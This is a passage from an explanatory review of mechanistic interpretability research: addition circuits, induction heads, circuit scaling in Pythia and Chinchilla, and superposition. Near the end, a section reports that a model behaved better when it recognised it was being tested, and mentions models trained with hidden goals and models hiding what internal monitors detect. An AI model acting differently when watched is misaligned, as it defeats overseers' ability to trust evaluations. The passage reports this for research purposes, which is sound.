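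A second experiment shows that the pretrained model's token embeddings matter. GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million weights, reached only 53.95 per cent accuracy when trained on addition from scratch. The researchers then trained it with the token embeddings from the pretrained GPT-2-small, which they kept fixed, and random starting values for all other weights. Accuracy rose to 100 per cent with each of five random seeds, and the network learned much faster.

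So the attention modules and MLPs can learn to add from the addition questions alone, if they receive the numbers in a suitable form. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of the two GPT-2-XL models, because here only the embeddings are pretrained. But GPT-2 normally uses the same vectors to read tokens and to compute logits, so the embeddings probably help with both the input and the output.

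### Why modular addition is different

The small networks that learned modular addition represented numbers as waves even though they had no pretrained embeddings. The wraparound in modular addition explains this. Modulo 113, the sum of 112 and 1 is 0, so two sums of almost equal size can have answers at opposite ends of the number range. A position on a circle can represent this jump, which an estimate of size cannot do. Ordinary sums up to 520 have no such jump, so an estimate of size can get close to the answer.

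Two years later, Zhou's group tested this explanation in *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) by training transformers with about 300 million weights from scratch on addition. In one version, all numbers and sums were below 1,000, and each was a single token. They point out that these sums are the same under ordinary addition, addition modulo 1,000 and addition modulo 1,111, so the data doesn't favour any particular period.

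The results in this version depended on chance and on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. With the AdamW optimiser, the network grokked with one random seed and never generalised with another. In every run, a linear classifier failed to read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from its embedding.

The other version used numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokeniser cuts into chunks of three. To add 274,815 and 391,502, the network has to add the last chunks, 815 and 502. The result is 1,317, of which it writes 317 and carries 1. The first chunks then give 274 + 391 + 1 = 666, and the answer is 666,317. In general, each chunk of the answer is

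cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

where γᵢ is the carry, 0 or 1. This is modular addition. Because 1,000 is 2³ × 5³, waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 fit into it a whole number of times. With both optimisers they tried, the networks learned these periods, and a linear classifier could read the remainders almost perfectly.

Because nine-digit sums are also harder and more numerous, Fu and colleagues trained on six-digit addition with two tokenisers. The network given chunks of three digits learned the periods 2, 5 and 10, but the network given most numbers as single tokens did not. When they wrote the numbers in base 15 instead of base 10, the remainders a classifier could read were those for 3, 5 and 15.

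These results narrow the claim by Zhou and colleagues that pretraining is crucial for the mechanism. Pretraining was crucial for small sums in single tokens under their training settings. But a network can learn the same features without pretraining if the task's format forces it to add with wrap-around.

### Addition in pretrained models that nobody fine-tuned

Fine-tuning might have created some of what Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL, so they also examined two other pretrained models, GPT-J with 6 billion weights and Phi-2 with 2.7 billion. They left the weights unchanged and put four solved examples in each prompt. The outputs of the attention modules and MLPs had peaks at similar periods. GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93 per cent of cases, and Phi-2's in 73 per cent. One would expect such errors from a model that gets the last digit right but the size wrong.

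Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of numbers below 100. They model the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix C times a list of nine values:

h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

The first value grows steadily with *a* while the others trace circles, so the authors call this shape a helix. To test whether GPT-J uses it, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the formula's value for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21. Substituting the real activation raised it by 8.34, an approximation using the nine directions in which activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial in *a* raised it by only 3.09.

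They then traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers:

- Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token of the prompt.
- MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for a + b.
- MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads convert this helix into logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this with the Clock, the algorithm that adds angles by multiplying sines and cosines. But they acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which is the step that distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. Their evidence therefore supports rotation as a description of the inputs and outputs, but leaves open how the MLPs compute the outputs from the inputs.

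Kantamneni and Tegmark also attribute computing the sum mainly to the MLPs, whereas Zhou and colleagues attribute computing the remainders mainly to attention. The two results may be compatible, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found five late attention heads that read the finished helix for a + b from earlier MLPs and write it to the logits. Filtering the high frequencies out of such heads would damage the last digit even though the heads had not computed it. The experiments also used different models, so nobody yet knows whether the method or the model explains the disagreement.

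Other researchers doubt that pretrained models use a single algorithm. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that these models rely on many neurons that each follow a simple rule, such as activating when a number is in a certain range. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises work by Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats the carry as a continuous quantity that noise can push over the boundary to the next digit.

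Part of this dispute is about description, since a neuron that is active when the answer is even both follows a simple rule and is a feature with period 2. But the accounts also disagree about carrying, where a purpose-built model can provide clearer evidence than a pretrained one. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication represents the carry explicitly if the numbers come in a suitable format. According to the paper, this is consistent with the studies of large models, because those models' training data never forced them to carry systematically. If that is right, the small model shows what a transformer can learn but provides little evidence about what GPT-J learned.

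### Counting months with ordinary addition

Calendar questions allow a closer comparison with the networks trained on modular addition, because a question like "What month is six months after August?" is addition modulo 12. Llama-3.1-8B also represents the months as points on a circle, so a researcher who knew only the small networks would expect it to answer by rotating August six steps around it.

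Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 into February. The features involved have periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than a period of 12.

They showed this by moving activations between prompts. They found a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries the result, then copied the values along these directions from the prompt "6+8=" to a question about months. The model answered "February" about as reliably as it answers ordinary questions about months. They also copied the values from "six months after August" to an addition prompt. The model then tended to answer 14, and never a month. It gave the expected sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114.

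The circle of months is present at the word "August" but not where the model combines the two inputs, which is in layer 18 at the last token. Feucht and colleagues trace this step to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer's MLP. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. Their role is well supported, but the periodic features may not be the whole mechanism, since the researchers had to amplify these features tenfold to steer the model's answers.

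Llama-3.1-8B answers 82 per cent of the month questions correctly when the offset is at most a year, and most of its mistakes occur when the answer passes December. When it answered a month question incorrectly, copying the activations to an addition prompt still produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. A network trained only on addition modulo 12 has no ordinary addition to reuse, so studying it would not reveal this weakness.

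### Finding the recipient with 26 heads or with two

The other paired comparison concerns indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues described how GPT-2-small does this. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups:

- Three duplicate-token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Two previous-token heads and four induction heads obtain the same information by a longer route.
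- Four S-inhibition heads pass the information to the last word, "to", and reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
- Three name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
- Eight backup heads copy "Mary" mainly when researchers ablate the name movers, and two negative heads lower the logit of "Mary".

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a far smaller network from scratch on a symbolic version of the task. The network has one layer with two attention heads, a residual stream of 8 dimensions, and no MLP. Its vocabulary is six names and two markers. Each input is an opening marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a closing marker. At the closing marker, the network must predict the name that occurred only once, and it does so correctly for every sequence.

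Adhikari compared each head's output with the directions of the two names. The output of one head is closest to their sum, and the output of the other is closest to their difference. For the sequence John, Mary, John, an idealised version of the calculation is

(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 · Mary

"Mary" receives a logit of 1 + 1 = 2 and "John" receives 1 − 1 = 0. In the trained network, the logit for "John" cancels only roughly, because the second head's output also points partly along the sum.

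A network with a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. Adhikari suggests that one head cannot both detect the right name and copy it. Another, simpler reason is that a head passes all values through the same matrix and averages them with positive weights, so it can add names but has no direct way to add one and subtract another.

The network does not need to notice that a name occurs twice. Since the names always stand in the same three places, it is enough to add the first two and subtract the third:

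John + Mary − John = Mary

John + Mary − Mary = John

Two of Adhikari's experiments suggest that the network relies on position in this way. When all names had the same averaged embedding, the second head still attended mainly to the third name. A network trained without information about position reached only about 70 per cent accuracy.

Adhikari also reports that the second head attends to whichever of the first two names is not repeated. But a one-layer network cannot compare names before computing its attention scores. The query always comes from the closing marker, and each key depends only on the token at its own position, so a name gets the same score whether or not it appears again. One name can affect another's attention weight only through the softmax, which makes the weights sum to one. GPT-2-small, in contrast, has several heads that detect the repetition.

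### Whether broad training makes circuits needlessly complex

Adhikari argues that circuits in broadly trained models may be overly complex because the model has to perform many tasks, and that training on one task reveals a simpler mechanism. The two circuits are consistent with this claim, but comparing them does not test it because almost everything else differs between them too.

The most important difference is the task. There are only 60 possible sequences (30 ordered pairs of names, with either name repeated), and every training batch contained all of them, so the network never had to handle a sequence it had not seen. GPT-2-small has to find names in sentences of varying length and wording, where adding and subtracting fixed positions would fail. A circuit of two heads may be enough for the 60 sequences and useless for the sentences that Wang and colleagues used. Adhikari acknowledges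 that the study does not show how much variation the small circuit could handle.

Depth also matters, and GPT-2-small has twelve layers. Adhikari trained another network on the same 60 sequences, this time with two layers of one head each. The heads could have worked independently, but the second learned to depend on the first. Blocking the first layer's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100 per cent. So a network with more than one layer can develop a multi-step circuit even when its training is as narrow as possible.

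Some of the 26 heads that GPT-2-small uses for the task look redundant, since the eight backup heads contribute little as long as the name movers work. But this redundancy could come from dropout rather than from the number of tasks the model learned. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it doesn't depend too much on any one of them.

The addition experiment is a better test because the architecture and the questions were the same in both cases. Narrow training produced a simpler mechanism, in which a single MLP determined the answer. The pretrained model used attention modules and MLPs in many layers. The added complexity was useful, at least in this case, since the pretrained model made about a twentieth as many mistakes.

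### What fine-tuning changes

Researchers often study a pretrained model after fine-tuning it on the task that interests them, as Zhou and colleagues did. If fine-tuning creates a new mechanism, they learn little about the original model by studying it.

Two studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly reuses mechanisms a model already has. In 2023 Samyak Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small transformers whose abilities they knew, including networks compiled with Tracr. An ability that seemed to have disappeared was usually still present, and a little further training brought it back. They concluded that fine-tuning had added a thin "wrapper" around the old mechanism. In 2024 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. Versions fine-tuned on other data, including arithmetic, were better at this but still used largely the same circuit.

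In both studies the model already had the ability before fine-tuning. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, instead study tasks that are new to the model. They report that the neurons that seem important before fine-tuning differ drastically from those that govern the task afterwards. Their explanation is that a model has no mechanism for a task it cannot yet do, so an analysis done before fine-tuning cannot find one.

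This matters because developers commonly locate the neurons responsible for a task and then train only those. For a new task, they may freeze the neurons that the model needs in order to learn. Chen and colleagues propose fine-tuning briefly on 1 per cent of the data, at 1 per cent of the usual learning rate, and using this small change to estimate which neurons will matter in the end.

The studies also measure different things, so their findings are easier to reconcile than they seem. The ranking of important neurons can change a lot while the model keeps using the same general method. The claim that a circuit survives fine-tuning is about the method, or about parts larger than neurons, such as attention heads.

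The evidence suggests that a model's addition mechanism can come partly from pretraining and partly from training on addition. The periodic number embeddings exist before fine-tuning, and pretraining alone can produce a mechanism that uses them, as it did in the prompted models. But in the GPT-2-small experiment, every layer above the pretrained embeddings started from random weights, so training on addition must have built the rest of the mechanism.

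Fu and colleagues add evidence that good number embeddings speed up fine-tuning. They pretrained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with every number replaced by a random one, keeping each number as common as before. When they fine-tuned both on sums of six or nine digits, the first model learned considerably faster. But the second model couldn't learn anything about numbers from the surrounding text, so the embeddings may not be the only reason for the difference.

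### Separating pretraining from size, data and task

Pretraining involves a text corpus, an architecture and a training procedure, any of which could cause the periodic number features. Fu and colleagues varied these one at a time in models of about 300 million weights, and trained most of the models on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages.

They distinguish two signs of a periodic feature: a peak in the Fourier spectrum of the embeddings at periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and a linear classifier's ability to read the remainder from the embedding. They found the peak in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A peak alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful. They direct this criticism at earlier work, including that of Zhou and colleagues.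 It applies to the argument from embedding spectra but not to the filtering experiments, which measured effects on the answers.

The classifier gave very different results depending on the text. The score below, Cohen's κ, is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. It refers to the remainder after division by 10, which is the last digit:

| Training text | κ |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
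| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Only two neighbouring tokens at a time | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged for a series from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random one | about 0 |

The useful features thus come from the context in which numbers appear, both the surrounding words and the other numbers nearby. Architecture matters too. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had even stronger Fourier peaks after training on the unchanged text, but its score remained near 0. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to a running total as in a transformer, raised the score to 39.

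Size has little effect on these features. In the published GPT-2 with 124 million weights, κ for the last digit is 99.9, the same as in DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. For the remainder after division by 7, however, the classifier did no better than chance, or barely better, on models of up to 8 billion weights, but scored 84.4 on DeepSeek-V3. That model is also newer and had different training data, so its size may not be the cause.

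For addition, the high-frequency features in GPT-2-XL come from pretraining on text, while the small networks' features come from a task whose answers wrap around. Training data probably also explains why Llama's method for months differs from the rotation in small networks. A model trained on general text needs ordinary addition for many purposes and can reuse it for months. Nobody has trained a model of Llama's size on months alone, so size remains a possible explanation.

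The difference between the two indirect-object circuits can't be attributed to any single cause, because size, depth, data and task all changed together. Training GPT-2-small's architecture from scratch only on the sentences Wang and colleagues used would isolate the effect of broad training. If the resulting circuit had far fewer than 26 heads and handled new sentences equally well, that would support Adhikari's claim, which currently lacks such evidence.

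## Whether findings in small models hold in large ones

A researcher who explains a small model usually hopes to learn something about large ones. The large model may contain the same circuit, with the same steps in the same order. It may share only a type of component, such as an attention head that copies names, and use it in different circuits. Or the two models may share no mechanism, and the small one is useful only for developing a method that also works on the large one. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because a method that works on a large model can uncover a circuit that no small model has.

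### Induction heads

The best-documented shared component is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains A B C A B, where each letter stands for some token, and the model has to predict the next one. Two heads in successive layers are enough to predict C:

- In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The stream at C now records that B came before it.
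- In the second layer, the induction head forms a query at the last B that amounts to "which position has B before it?" The key at C matches.
- The induction head copies C to the last position and raises its logit.

The letters can stand for any tokens, so the mechanism also works on sequences that never occurred in the training data. It normally needs two layers, because the induction head can match "preceded by B" only after another head has written that information into the residual stream. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025), a model with no layers learns only which token tends to follow which, while a model with one attention layer can also learn that a particular earlier word makes a particular continuation more likely.

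In small attention-only models, researchers can find the induction mechanism in the weights. Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, considered this analysis much more complicated in large models with MLPs, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences. A head in a large model may therefore meet the definition with differently organised weights. They looked for separate evidence that the mechanism is the same and that these heads contribute to in-context learning (using earlier text to predict later text) in general.

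Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. Barez and colleagues explain that this subtraction removes most of the effect of a model's general skill. Kendiukhov reports that Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models, and that every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. The drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, regardless of the model's size. Induction heads formed in the same period.

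Since the timing could be a coincidence, Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They built the previous-token head's function into the attention computation, so that an induction head could form in a single layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is better evidence than ablating an induction head in a trained model, which shows only that the model depends on it.

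Later work on Pythia, a family of open language models, shows similar timing. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that induction heads appear soon after 2 billion tokens of training in most models between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token emerge at roughly the same checkpoints in versions of Pythia-14M with different random seeds.

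How abruptly induction heads form is less certain than when they form. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their contributions added up to a sharp change. A researcher looking for a single head responsible for that change may therefore not find one.

### The same circuit at different sizes and stages of training

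Tigges and colleagues also asked whether whole circuits carry over from small models to large ones. The Pythia models suit this question because they share their training data and basic design, and each has 154 checkpoints saved over 300 billion tokens of training. Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in models with up to 2.8 billion weights and measured task performance in models with up to 12 billion.

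The researchers used four simple tasks. One was indirect object identification, the task with John and Mary. In another, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The other two test whether pronouns match a name and whether verbs agree with their subjects. At each checkpoint, they estimated the importance of every connection between attention heads and MLPs. They kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from an altered prompt.

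Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens in models of every size tested, during or just before the model learned the task. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. On indirect object identification, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned fastest, and those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-weight model.

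Individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The main successor head, which predicts the next item in a series such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost this function near the end of training while another head took it over. A researcher who had labelled the heads at one checkpoint would have had the wrong labels later, even though performance on the tasks remained steady.

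The researchers also tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They worked out the indirect-object circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M, then measured how much each of its steps mattered at other checkpoints and in larger models. In one step, S-inhibition heads influence the name movers by steering their attention away from the repeated name. The score for this step is the effect of ablating that influence, divided by the effect of ablating the influence of all earlier heads on the name movers. Most scores were above 50 per cent, and those for the heads that write the answer were above 70 per cent. No model showed a dramatic shift while its heads were exchanging roles.

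The circuits still differed in some respects. Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, but larger models do. More surprisingly, copy-suppression heads hurt performance on this task in GPT-2-small but help in Pythia. These heads lower the probability of a word that has already occurred and that the model is about to predict. They lower the logit of the right name in GPT-2-small, and mainly that of the wrong name in Pythia. So recognising a component's type isn't enough to know what it contributes.

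Larger models also used larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLPs in the circuit was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. This makes the circuit harder for a person to follow in a large model, even if the algorithm is the same.

This is good evidence that one algorithm persists across a range of sizes, but the test started from the circuit in the smallest model that could do the task. At a score of 50 per cent, a model may also reach the answer by other routes, and a larger model could have routes that Pythia-160M lacks. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow more algorithms, and that they cannot tell from a single model family whether other architectures or training data would give the same result.

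A small model is informative only if it can do the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits in five Pythia models. The four larger models were at least 92.9 per cent accurate, but Pythia-70M reached only 30 to 67 per cent, and several of its circuit measurements differed from those of the larger models. Such differences may come from weak performance rather than size itself.

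### Applying the methods to a 70-billion-parameter model

Some abilities are missing from small models altogether. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied one in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. They chose multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional exam topics, and asked how the model gets from the text of the correct answer to its letter. They scored three models of the same family by the letter and by the text of the answer, where guessing gives 25 per cent:

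| Weights | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-weight model has some of the knowledge but cannot name the correct letter. It also failed a test that required no knowledge, only picking the option that contained a given token. No one could have found this circuit by analysing the smaller models. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the ability appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for a network. If so, a small model trained on many such questions might learn it, though perhaps with a different circuit.

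The researchers used the same methods as in small models. They computed how much each component contributed directly to the logit of the correct answer's letter. Of Chinchilla's 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80 per cent of the positive contributions. When the researchers replaced the activations of these 45 with those from a question with a different answer, they recovered almost all of the model's performance on that other question.

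The two components with the largest direct contributions had much less effect when Lieberum and colleagues patched them one at a time and let the change spread through the model. They had no satisfying explanation, but suspected that other parts of the model adjust its confidence or compensate for the change. They had also identified mainly the end of the circuit, and did not investigate how the model determines which answer is true.

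They then examined "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. On ordinary questions, the queries, keys and values of such a head could each be reduced to three dimensions without loss of performance. The queries and keys seemed to encode a position in a list, such as "third item". If that were the whole explanation, it should also hold when other letters replace A, B, C and D, but it accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour with random letters.

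The methods for finding important components worked on a model over 500 times the size of GPT-2-small. Understanding what those components represent was harder, and the explanation partly failed on inputs that differed only slightly from the originals. This failure matters for predicting how a large model will behave in new situations.

### Theories of how models learn

A mathematical theory can also carry over from small to large models. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses simple statistics of the text to derive what a transformer's weights should look like early in training. The theory covers transformers that have attention but no MLPs and start from very small random weights.

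At the start, such a model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, 1/V. The first training steps correct the difference between this guess and the text. For a current token i and a next token j, the output weight therefore grows in proportion to

B_ij = P(i) · P(j | i) − P(i)/V

where P(i) is the share of i among all tokens and P(j | i) is how often j follows i. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that "red" makes up 0.2 per cent of a text with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and that "ball" follows it 10 per cent of the time. Then B is 0.002 × 0.1 − 0.002/3,000, or about 0.0002. For a word that never follows "red", B is slightly negative.

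The other weights combine B with further statistics. One measures which tokens are interchangeable because similar tokens precede them, such as "happy" and "sad". Another measures which tokens occur anywhere before a given token in the text, which associates "fish" with "pond". According to the formulas, the output weights grow in proportion to the number of training steps, the value weights roughly with the square of that number, and the attention weights roughly with its fourth power. So a model learns which token follows which before it learns where to attend.

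Im and colleagues first tested this on a three-layer attention-only model trained on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They compared the real weights with the predicted ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. With a low learning rate, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for 100 epochs. With a learning rate ten times higher, it was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100.

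By then the loss had fallen from 8.00 nats, the loss from guessing at random among 3,000 words, to 5.35. At that loss the model typically gives the correct word a probability of about 0.5 per cent, so it has learned little of what a useful language model has to learn. The theory fits the beginning of training very well, but the beginning is the easiest part to fit.

The second test used Pythia-1.4B, which has MLPs and several attention heads per layer. The researchers could not compare its weights with the theory directly, so they compared the associations between tokens in the model with those the theory predicts. Early in training, the two agreed very closely in all layers, except for attention in the first layer. Later the model moved away from these simple associations, starting in the early layers, though it largely kept them for some time. The basic associations therefore also appear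 in a realistic architecture. But this comparison is less exact than the one on TinyStories, and the theory does not describe what the model learns once it moves away from them.

Other theories depend on more artificial conditions. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025) analysed a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training changes the model's weights along only 19 dimensions, and found in experiments that three of these account for the induction head. The time until the head emerges grows with the square of the text length. The proof does not cover ordinary text, where training must fit many other patterns with the same weights.

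Research on grokking, or delayed generalisation, raises the same problem. According to Barez and colleagues, no study has yet shown that quantitative results on grokking transfer directly to large-scale pretraining. Grokking experiments differ from pretraining in that they use small datasets, repeat them for many epochs and typically depend on weight decay. The epoch at which a small network generalises therefore does not predict when a language model will acquire an ability.

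In modular addition, the mechanism develops before the network's accuracy improves, and there is some evidence that this also happens in language models. Barez and colleagues describe examples: attention patterns that follow grammar formed before a model improved on a grammar test, and circuits for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge was not improving. But researchers identified nearly all such early signs after training had ended, so they have not yet shown that these signs can be used to predict a new ability.

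### Whether to start with small models

Because the record is mixed, researchers disagree about where to focus their effort. One objection to small models is that the methods that work best on a network with one task and few features may depend on that simplicity and fail on real models.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a related view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team, led by Neel Nanda, who also led the study of modular addition, has given up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks and now concentrates on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It advises against using toy models, or even GPT-2-small, by default for exploratory work, because researchers can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It does not rule out such projects but expects a more convincing case for their usefulness.

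The team gives several reasons for the change. It was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Models also compensate for damage to their parts, which makes ablation results hard to interpret. They increasingly reason in long chains and use external tools, and recent models show behaviours that researchers previously could not study.

One of these behaviours is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0 per cent. It rose to about 8 per cent after researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team takes this as evidence that partial understanding can be enough.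 Toy networks cannot recognise a test, so the experiment could not have been done on one.

To avoid fooling itself, the team recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for the real goal. For example, a model can be trained to have a hidden goal, and researchers who don't know the goal can be asked to find it. When the model studied is far from future systems, the team expects to learn mainly which methods work, and considers most findings about the model itself of little direct use. The Chinchilla study fits this expectation fairly well, since the methods carried over better than the explanation.

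Leo Gao, the lead author of the work on weight-sparse transformers, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should keep aiming for full understanding. Gao gives two main reasons. First, behaviour alone often cannot distinguish between competing explanations, for instance when a model may be deceiving its users. Second, future systems will probably differ a lot from present ones, so researchers need to know why a safety method works to judge whether it will keep working.

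Gao's plan starts with simpler models. Researchers would use what they learn from a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, to build an interpretable GPT-2. They might find patterns that recur in many models and use them to make their methods more efficient. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues set a moderate-sized model as the eventual target in the announcement of their weight-sparse models. They suggest that fully interpreting even one at the level of GPT-3 could greatly help researchers develop a general theory of cognition.

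Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its explanation and see whether the model gets worse. They can also test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which Gao presents as room for measurable progress. A sceptic could take the same score as a sign that the goal is far away. In the online debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant similarly argues that the field as a whole fails to explain much of models' performance.

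One reader of Gao's post objected that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that a weaker goal of giving well-supported answers to particular questions would hardly differ from the pragmatic programme. Another wanted to go further than Gao and fully understand one-layer models before moving on to two layers and then four. A third thought pragmatic methods have a limited future, because training a model against a simple internal signal encourages it to hide what the signal detects.

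In an appendix to their post, the DeepMind researchers accept that undirected basic science may produce the most important discoveries, and they want part of the field to pursue it. But they think too many researchers already prefer it. They also expect the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, so knowledge of today's largest models is more likely to remain useful. Someone who expects a very different kind of AI, or has several decades to wait, has more reason to agree with Gao.

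Both sides agree that the most interpretable models are too expensive to replace the largest ones, but they disagree about the value of understanding a model that nobody will deploy. Gao's case depends on finding mechanisms in such models that also occur in ordinary dense models. At least one does, since an attack on bracket counting that researchers derived from a weight-sparse model also works on dense ones.

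## How pretraining packs many features into shared neurons

A large model can contain the same circuit as a small one and still be much harder to read, because few of its neurons respond to only one thing. Elhage and colleagues describe neurons with a single clear meaning as rare in large language models but common in some image classifiers. The cause matters when choosing a model to study, because if some training data make neurons respond to several things, a purpose-built model may be readable only because its researcher left those data out.

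### A toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a very small network. Its input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the compressed space. Because the same matrix reads the features out again, every active feature i also adds Wⱼ · Wᵢ times its strength to the output for feature j. This unwanted contribution is called interference. It is zero if the two directions are perpendicular, but a space of m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions. Training minimises the squared error, in which each feature counts according to its importance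 Iᵢ:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the best solution is always to give the m most important features perpendicular directions and ignore the rest. With the ReLU, the best solution depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained the network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were never zero, it represented only the two most important ones. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

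The simplest example of how the ReLU helps is two features that share a single dimension, one with direction +1 and the other with direction −1. If only the first is active, the second receives a negative input, which the ReLU turns into zero, so both outputs are correct. The features cancel only when both are active.

### Five features on a pentagon

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, and all other pairs are 144° apart. If every vector has length 1, an active feature adds cos 72° = 0.31 to the output for each neighbour and cos 144° = −0.81 to each of the other two. With a bias of zero, features of strength 1 produce these outputs:

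| Active features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it, with some interference in the outputs for the features on either side. It can also recover two neighbouring features that are active together. But if features 1 and 3 are active, the largest output belongs to feature 2, which is inactive. If all five are active, their vectors add up to zero, so the network cannot recover any of them.

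Whether the pentagon reduces error overall depends on how often several features are active at once. Suppose all five features are equally important. With one feature active, the pentagon's squared error is 2 × 0.31² = 0.19. A network that used its two dimensions to represent only two features would have an error of 0 when either of those was active and 1 when any of the other three was, for an average of 0.6. With all five active, the pentagon's error is 5 and the other network's is 3. At 90 per cent sparsity, two or more features are active in only 8 per cent of inputs, so the pentagon's large errors are rare.

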